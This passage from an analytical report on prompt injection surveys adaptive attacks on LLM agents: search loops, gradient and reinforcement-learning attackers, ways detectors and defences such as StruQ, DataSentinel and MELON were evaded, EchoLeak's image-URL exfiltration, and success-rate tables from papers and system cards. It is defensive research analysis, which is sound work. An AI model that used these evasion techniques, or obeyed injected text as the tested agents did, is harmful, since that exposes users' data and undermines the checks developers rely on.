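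Let $S(D, a)$ be the success rate of attack text $a$ against defence $D$. A static test measures it for one fixed text, $a_0$. An attacker who comes later can use the best text in $A$, the set of everything he could write:

$$S(D, a_0) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(D, a)$$

Suppose there are only two ways to word an injection, and two defences. Defence A blocks the first wording every time and the second only 10% of the time, and defence B does the reverse. A developer who tests with only the first wording will choose defence A and report an attack success rate of 0%. The attacker then uses the second wording and succeeds 90% of the time. He would have done just as well against defence B by using the first wording, so the developer's test gave her no reason to prefer either defence.

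### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a four-step loop of propose, score, select and update. Suppose the supplier is determined to get the Lisbon sentence into Dana's summaries. He opens an account with the email assistant Dana uses and sends himself test messages. He proposes ten versions of the line, scores each by how close the summary comes to containing the sentence, selects the best few, and updates his approach based on what went wrong. When a version works reliably in his own mailbox, he sends it to Dana.

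Scoring attempts is the hard part of an adaptive attack. An agent either forwards the password-reset emails or doesn't, so nearly all early attempts score zero and the attacker can't tell which came close. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model read the agent's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. One of the attacks in Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* scores each attempt by the number of character edits between the agent's output and the tool call the attacker wants, so a call to the right tool with the wrong data scores better than an ordinary summary.

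Gradient attacks such as GCG use the target model's weights to decide which tokens to swap. Evolutionary attacks keep a pool of candidate injections and usually have a language model rewrite the better ones. Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights, so it gets better at writing injections in general. People can also write, test and revise injections themselves.

These methods need different kinds of access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who can query it and see the probabilities of its output tokens, and attackers who see only the text it produces. They set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because, as in cryptography, they want a defence to hold against someone who knows its design and has ample resources. They wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in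 a day.

### Tests in early 2025

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 50% on 100 test cases. The defences included delimiters, repeating the user's request, detectors and adversarial training. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

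To beat a detector, they had GCG look for a string that fooled the agent and the detector together:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text as harmless. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A detector based on DeBERTa flagged 61% of the original injections. With the added strings, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors in much the same way in 2017.

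The plain injections hijacked the Llama agent in only 9% of cases, even without a defence. With a defence in place and a string optimised against it, the rate was over 50%. A low rate in a static test can therefore result from a weak attack rather than an effective defence.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of both the agent and the detector, which is more access than an attacker usually has. They tested each defence alone and didn't measure its effect on ordinary tasks. Their adversarial strings controlled only the agent's first step, and did little to help attacks that needed a second one, such as sending data the agent had just fetched to the attacker.

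The Gemini report, published by Google DeepMind in May 2025, used attacks that need only the model's output or its probabilities. The attacker tried to make Gemini send him private data from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. He needed a single text that worked in conversations he had never seen, as would someone sending the same email to thousands of people. In every scenario, at least one of three search methods found a text that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of unseen conversations. A highly successful text could cost less than $10 to produce.

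The researchers then tried the three methods on eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, searching against the defended model did at least as well as reusing texts optimised on the undefended one. The reused texts did better in the other eight, and the researchers suspect this is due to an effect like gradient masking, in which a defence gives the search poor feedback without being robust. A tester whose adaptive attack fails should therefore also try texts that worked elsewhere.

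Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had succeeded before. On 1,799 prompts containing texts optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The defence looked weaker against new searches run on Gemini 2.5. The figures here are the percentage of unseen conversations in which the best text succeeded.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
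|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with a language model | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Language model with a critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Random tokens added to a plain command | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The training almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens but left the model vulnerable to readable ones. The training data did not include the calendar tool, which may explain why the tree search still worked so well on that tool.

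### Twelve defences and their later rates

Nasr and colleagues released their paper in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, using the methods they thought most likely to work against each one. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

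For eight of these ten, they ran an evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attack texts, producing eight new versions at a time, and the search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case. For StruQ and DataSentinel, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. This attacker read the part of each paper that explains the defence, then made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case, revising its text after every response. It also had access to the models' output probabilities. The evolutionary search did not need these against agents, but against detectors it received the detector's confidence score.

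The table compares earlier rates, in percent, with those that Nasr and colleagues reached. Where the earlier rate comes from their own static test, the attack was AgentDojo's standard injection.

| Defence | Earlier attack success rate | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1 (static test) | Above 95 |
| Repeated user request | As low as 1 (static test) | Above 95 |
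| StruQ | Low on hand-written attacks (developers) | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2 (developers) | 96 |
| Protect AI detector | 15 (static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90 |
| PromptGuard detector | 26 (static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94 |
| PIGuard detector | 0 (static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 71 |
| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter | 28 (static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90 |
| DataSentinel | At most 7 missed (developers) | Evaded in every case |
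| MELON | 0.2 on average (developers, GPT-4o) | 95 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Readers can't use these rates to rank the defences, because the models, tasks, attack methods and definitions of success differ between rows. On StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while on AgentDojo the attacker had to get an agent to take an action.

The defence also contributed little to some of the low starting figures. The 1% for spotlighting comes from a model that already had Meta-SecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard injection succeeded in 28% of cases with spotlighting and 30% without it, so spotlighting hardly helped even against a non-adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues describe their version as using delimiters, the variant that Hines and colleagues advised against, but Google's researchers scattered the markers throughout the text and still found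 only a marginal benefit against non-adaptive attacks.

The 2% and 96% attack success rates for Meta-SecAlign measure different things. The 2% is the share of cases in which one fixed text worked, and the 96% is the share in which at least one of up to 800 texts did. Where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 37 queries, the same as an attack with an independent 1.9% chance on each attempt would need. However, sending the same fixed text 800 times would mostly hijack the same few cases again. The search succeeded in the other cases by varying the text, as a real attacker can.

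The next table shows how much the defences hinder the user and the attacker. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The median query counts include only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: attack success (%) | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
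| None | 74.2 | 13 | 75 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3 | 14 | 47 | 73.5 |
| Repeated request | 73.2 | 14 | 69 | 38 |
| Protect AI | 39.2 | 30 | 81 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39.2 | 46 | 49 | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2 | 21 | 75 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 58.8 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
| MELON | 57.7 | 20 | 71 | 110 |

The choice of model mattered more than most of these defences. Undefended GPT-5 Mini was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any of them except PIGuard, which blocked almost half of the ordinary tasks that Gemini could otherwise complete. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would also hijack GPT-5 Mini in most cases, but they haven't shown this. Their searches usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although they suggest running several in parallel.

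### How each kind of defence failed

Repeating the user's request is meant to keep the model on that task. The successful injections against this defence presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, such as a check required to access the data. Reminding the model of the task doesn't prevent this, because the model takes the attacker's step in order to finish the task.

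The attacks on StruQ mostly imitated system-level instructions. StruQ's software deletes reserved markers from the data, but it can't delete prose that sounds official. The model had been trained on a limited set of injections, and Nasr and colleagues compare its failure to early attempts to train image classifiers on attacks prepared in advance.

Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office notes, such as an announcement of a new company policy or a correction to a calendar entry. Nothing in their wording showed that they were false. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary mail, and PIGuard and Protect AI already blocked many legitimate tasks.

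DataSentinel checks whether retrieved text distracts a separate model from repeating a secret key. The attacker wanted the assistant to sort messages into spam and normal, although the user had asked whether they were positive or negative. The successful injection described the user's task as a clue for doing the attacker's, so it changed the result without seeming to change the subject. The redirected assistant was over 80% accurate at the attacker's task, about as accurate as it was without the defence.

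In the training run against DataSentinel, every attempt failed at first. About halfway through, a few texts partly got past the detector, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked. A researcher who had stopped before then would have reported that the defence was robust.

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and blocks any tool call that appears in both runs. The search reached a 76% success rate against it on Llama 3.3 70B without using any information about the defence, because some texts happened to work only in the run with the real request. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it raised the rate to 95% by writing conditional instructions that applied to the user's task but had the agent do something harmless when asked for a summary.

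An attacking model can also raise its score in ways that don't test the defence. While training against StruQ, one learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which made the defended model more likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge combined a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, and the contest covered ten models and five defences. Participants could see the task and the goal and watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

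People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. People also needed fewer queries overall. The comparison somewhat favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in about 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

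Most individual submissions failed. Against the GPT-5 models, at most 2.4% succeeded in any challenge for which Nasr and colleagues give rates. These rates don't measure how well a defence works, because participants chose what to submit and often resubmitted shorter versions of successful texts to earn more points. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), but this doesn't show that spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

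Automated attacks can build on attacks that people have found. *IterInject* (2026) starts its search with 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues derived from their public contest. A language model then refines each injection using a diagnosis of why the previous attempt failed, and adds new strategies to the list.

### Attackers that learn from rare successes

Reinforcement learning has trouble with strong defences because there is so little success to learn from. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain the problem using GRPO, the method that Nasr and colleagues' attacker also used. The attacking model writes a group of injections, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each text more or less likely according to its advantage:

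$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all ten attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one succeeds, $\bar{r}$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.3, so the successful text gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. The attacker then tends to copy that one text, so its attempts become more alike and it stops exploring before finding anything that works widely.

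RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that early successes on the undefended model make up for the lack of rewards. Yin and colleagues found this less effective on hard targets, possibly because success against an undefended model is a poor predictor of success against a defended one. PISmith attacks only the defended model. It adds a reward for variety when the attempts become too similar, and increases that reward while most of them are failing. It also multiplies the advantage of rare successes, for example by up to five.

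The PISmith attack needs access only to the defended model's output. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attack model on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on 13 datasets with ten attempts per case. It succeeded more often than the seven other attacks they tried. Peng and colleagues later used PISmith to test the defence SecOPD.

### More attempts against current models

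Newer models often withstand a first attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack other models in 21 scenarios and revise its approach after each response. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

The attacker may have learned from its failures, but more attempts alone could explain much of the rise. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an attacker that writes 15 new texts without seeing any responses.

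Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Overall, attacks succeeded in 8.3% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, too close to show which model is more resistant. But in one scenario the rate was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. A test with a single attacker or only a few scenarios can easily miss a model's weakness.

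### A filter that held

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* a defence that their adaptive attacker never broke. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a system prompt and had an attacker ask for them directly, as a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the defender, with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, reworking the most successful ones and trying new strategies.

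The comparison covered nine configurations, one with no defence. None of the defended configurations leaked all the secrets in the first 25 rounds. In longer runs, most suddenly leaked them all after many rounds of leaking almost nothing. A filter on the user's input failed in round 39, security rules in the system prompt in round 49, and delimiters in round 84. An instruction hierarchy written into the prompt lasted until round 247, and rules at both the start and the end of the prompt until round 277.

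The two configurations that held both included an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000.) But the program that scored the attacks also looked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter removed nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that the filter and the scoring program would both miss a secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The result therefore shows that the filter worked as intended, but doesn't rule out leaks in these forms.

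Another of their results complicates the claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With every defence except the output filter combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so on this measure no attack extracted a complete secret.

This was a test of direct prompt injection, and its results apply only partly to Dana's case. Code can reliably block a known token, but the developer has no list of the sentences a supplier might want in a summary. Fixed rules are more useful for restricting actions than for filtering text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their test would inevitably fail against them. They note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

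### The defenders' replies

Defenders can fairly object that these attackers have more access than most real ones. The supplier doesn't know what Dana will ask, can't watch her assistant work, and may get only one email into her mailbox before she looks at it. Nasr and colleagues' search, by contrast, optimised each text for a known user task with up to 800 queries. A provider could also notice such a search and suspend the account, but the Gemini tests assumed no monitoring or query limits.

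This objection is strong against the tests by Zhan and colleagues, which needed access to the model's weights, but weaker against attacks that use only outputs, because the supplier can practise using his own account. He can easily see whether an email arrived at the address he chose. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that he usually can't tell whether the victim's own task also succeeded, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to practise in a set-up that he controls. Practice elsewhere can help, since the texts in the Gemini report worked in conversations that were not used in the search.

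Another reply is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks take more work. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which hardly matters to an attacker running a program on a test account. If the attacker had to send 37 emails to Dana herself, she would probably notice. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

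*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the best data on combining defences. In the calendar scenario, the tree search succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training alone. When the developers also placed a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information, the rate fell to 6.2%. Most of this drop is due to the warning, which had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But the warning addressed only the behaviour the test measured. It would not protect against the Lisbon line, and it could stop the assistant from sending a user's passport number to a travel agent when she asks it to.

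Most of the broken defences had never been tested against a strong adaptive attack during development. Developers of newer ones, such as RETA and SecOPD, have trained or tested their defences against attackers that learn. The PISmith attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

### Whether the contest is converging

Testing has improved quickly. PISmith appeared in March 2026, and by August the developers of a new defence were using it to test their own work. Attackers may also be running out of fundamentally new ideas. Nasr and colleagues' search covered encodings, other languages, fake system logs and much else, but they noticed no new strategy. If most successful injections are variations on a limited number of themes, training on those themes could keep reducing the success rate.

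Unlike the developer of a published defence, a company that runs its own models can respond to new attacks. Google tests its models continuously and trains new versions on attacks that beat the old ones, so an attacker may have to start again after each release. One round of this training gives only limited protection. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the old attack texts, but new searches still found texts that worked against it.

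The falling rates don't yet show that defenders are catching up. PISmith did much worse against SecOPD than against Meta-SecAlign, but that comparison covers only short text tasks, with ten attempts per case. Peng and colleagues attacked agents only with a fixed injection, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search made up to 800 queries per case against agents with Meta-SecAlign. If every case were equally hard and every attempt independent, a rate of 9.0% over ten attempts would rise to more than 99.9% over 800. The true figure is probably lower, since some cases may resist every text the attacker can write, but Peng and colleagues' ten attempts per case are too few to show how many.

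## How often injections succeed against deployed systems

The developer of a product like Dana's assistant may run probes on incoming text, block risky tool calls or pass some requests to another model, and an injection has to get past all of these defenses. Developers now publish attack success rates for such systems, mostly in system cards. Nearly all of these rates come from staged attacks, so they estimate how likely an injection is to work once sent, not how likely Dana is to receive one.

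### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, has some of the most detailed figures. It covers agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web. Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, attacked the coding and computer-use agents. Gray Swan had optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test. The browser attacks came from professional testers, who had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

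The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results. For browsing, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, safeguards off | Fable 5.1, safeguards on | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
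|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26 (31 of 40) | 2.05 (18 of 40) | 2.68 (27 of 40) | 0.39 (11 of 40) |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87 (38 of 40) | 12.80 (36 of 40) | 90.93 (40 of 40) | 18.21 (40 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07 (2 of 14) | 0.07 (2 of 14) | 0.18 (1 of 14) | 0.18 (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64 (10 of 110) | 0 (0 of 110) | 2.09 (7 of 110) | 0 (0 of 110) |

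Opus 5's attack success rate on the coding test rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when a newer attacker was used on the same scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Switching attackers also reversed the two models' ranking.

Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about the 200 attempts, though attackers can practise on their own accounts. Anthropic plans to make the newer attacker its main coding test, even though it makes the company's models look worse.

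The zeros for browsing are limited evidence that the models resist injections. The test was static, meaning that nobody revised the attacks against the models in the table. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios would be compatible with seeing no successes.

Fable 5.1's results also depend on a second model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier flags a request as high-risk cybersecurity work. Against the newer coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered led to a hijack, so every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and nearly nine in ten of the injections it received must have succeeded. A safeguard against misuse may therefore have made the product easier to hijack. However, the requests left to Fable may have contained weaker injections,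 and Gray Swan had trained at least the older attacker on earlier Claude models.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) implies a success rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, about 14 times Astra's.

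OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test may partly measure resistance to a familiar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the earlier results are not the probability of a breach in real use, and the same is true of these percentages.

In another OpenAI test, an agent encountered a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. The developers had repeatedly revised the board to tempt models. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

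### Public competitions and a shared benchmark

Each developer chooses its own scenarios and attackers, so readers can't use the developers' figures to compare companies. Public competitions test models from several developers against the same group of attackers.

Gray Swan ran a large red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents and succeeded more than 62,000 times (about 3.4%). Any violation of an agent's policies counted as a success, so these figures cover more than prompt injection. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers succeeded against every agent and that 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models.

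*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition limited to indirect injection, in which participants also had to hide the attack from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, so well over a thousand attacks must have succeeded. Concealment matters because a user can't report an attack if her assistant forwards her mail and then gives her a normal summary.

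Gray Swan turned such submissions into a benchmark by removing duplicates and keeping about 1,800 attacks that had worked well across different models. The scenarios involve serious harm, such as data theft or unauthorised payments. The table shows the estimated percentage chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards.

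| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 27.0 |

The rates for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose between July and September, most likely because Anthropic's September report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also began including answers from fallback models, but Fable 5.1 did about equally well on this benchmark with and without them. A rate on this benchmark is therefore meaningful only with its date.

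The comparison between companies is more like-for-like than most, but still imperfect. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while Astra had its safeguards on. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their texts to those models. The remaining models face attacks written for other models, so they probably look more resistant than they would against attacks written for them.

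Even the ranking of settings depends on the test. On this benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest at computer use, where the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. In Shade's results, coding was by far the easier target of the two. A company that relied on those results to let an agent operate a computer but not write code would be choosing the setting where this benchmark's attacks worked best.

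Gray Swan later launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injections succeeded within 15 attacks at a rate of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The average improvement among leading closed models therefore doesn't show how well an open model will resist injections when a company hosts it itself.

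PromptArmor, another security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts this, unless PromptArmor made the claim before the tracker appeared. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it organised both competitions and made Shade, so a gap in its collection of attacks could affect most of the figures in this section.

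### One attempt and many

By the formula given earlier, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts if the attempts are independent. Several tests report both the rate per attempt and the rate after many attempts, so readers can check that assumption. The table includes two older results, one for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. All rates are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the rate per attempt.

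| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, reported | At least one success, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | Over 99.9 |
| Opus 5, coding, older attacker | 2.68 | 200 | 67.5 | 99.6 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07 | 200 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

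In every row but the last, the formula predicts more success than the attackers had. The last row includes only two successes, in different scenarios, so it is weak evidence either way. The main reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt in one scenario and no chance in nine others. The average chance is 1%, from which the formula predicts success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each. But the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in only the first scenario, which is 10% of them.

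Attempts can also be too similar to count as separate. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If a model ignores a text once, it will often ignore a slight rewording too.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so his chance of success rises over time. The formula would then underestimate his overall chance if it used only the success rate of his first attempts. Such learning may explain part of the rise in success over 15 rounds that Jain and colleagues found.

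Anthropic points out that an attacker also doesn't need to target anyone in particular, because one text sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose each of 1,000 assistants has a 1% chance of obeying the email. If the chances are independent, about ten assistants will obey, and at least one almost certainly will. If all the assistants respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases. Products that run on the same model probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

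### Comparisons with a year earlier

Anthropic has changed its browser test more than once. In November 2025, the attacker combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, the rates for Opus 4.8 were 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In the September test, the rates for Opus 5 were 2.09% and zero.

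The figures without safeguards are much more likely to vary because the tests differed in difficulty than because Anthropic's models became four times as vulnerable in six months and then recovered. The September attacks, for instance, came from testers working against Opus 4.7, and each scenario allowed only ten attempts.

Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they mostly show progress. In the May test, the success rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. In the September test, it fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1. Safeguards usually lowered the rate more than a new model did, although the original browser safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5 in the November test.

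Attacks on computer use appear to have become much less successful since February 2026. With 200 attempts, attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios and Fable 5.1 in two of 14. The first figure equals 11 of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same number of scenarios for both models, but the scenarios themselves or the attackers may have been different.

OpenAI's older results are no more useful for comparison. The company has dropped two of its earlier injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them.

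### Attacks in the wild

Google's researchers scanned the public web for real injections and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Two measurements are not enough to establish a trend, and a percentage increase doesn't show how common the attacks are. Forcepoint, a security company, separately described ten real injection payloads it had found. Neither team found evidence of sophisticated campaigns.

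This is mildly reassuring about web pages, and it fits with *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which reported success rates of up to 4.2% for injections from real pages. It is weak evidence about email, because a web scan doesn't cover private messages like the supplier's to Dana, and an attacker with a working injection has good reason to send it privately to a few valuable targets. Attackers may also be improving, though the evidence for this is an expert's judgement rather than a count of incidents. iAfrica reports a warning from Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

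EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability found by researchers, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. As Cross notes, it let an attacker extract data without any action by the victim. The attacker only had to send an email containing an injected instruction. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and the instruction made it put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker's server. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025.

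The employee would not have needed to open the email or click on anything, so training staff to spot suspicious messages would not have helped. A defence that compared only tool calls, as MELON does, could also have missed the attack, because the data left through Copilot's written answer. Microsoft could close this route with ordinary code that controls which images an answer may load, which would protect the data even if the model still obeyed the email.

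### What developers say about a full solution

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A month earlier, after its improved safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks in the browser to about 1%, Anthropic wrote that this was still a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

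The Decoder's more hopeful title refers to Anthropic's July result for Opus 5, in which no browser attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. By September, Anthropic had a new set of browser attacks, some of which worked on Opus 5 with its safeguards off, but none with them on. One attack succeeded against Fable 5 with the same safeguards on, after the request had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic rated all the successful attacks in this test low in severity.

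Both companies now make relative claims. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model to date against prompt injection, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 the most robust of its Fable models. Anthropic also relies on two layers of safeguards, one for text entering the model and one for the actions it takes, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. But an attacker can look for a single text that defeats both, just as attackers have optimised strings to fool an agent and its detector together. Anthropic did not test this possibility with its browser attacks, which were written against an older model.

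## Whether the weakness can be removed

To ignore the Lisbon line every time, Dana's assistant has to recognize that the supplier wrote it, act on that knowledge, and judge correctly whether Dana wanted the supplier's instructions followed. It can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical proofs that no complete fix exists, but each proves less than it first appears to.

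### Knowing where text came from

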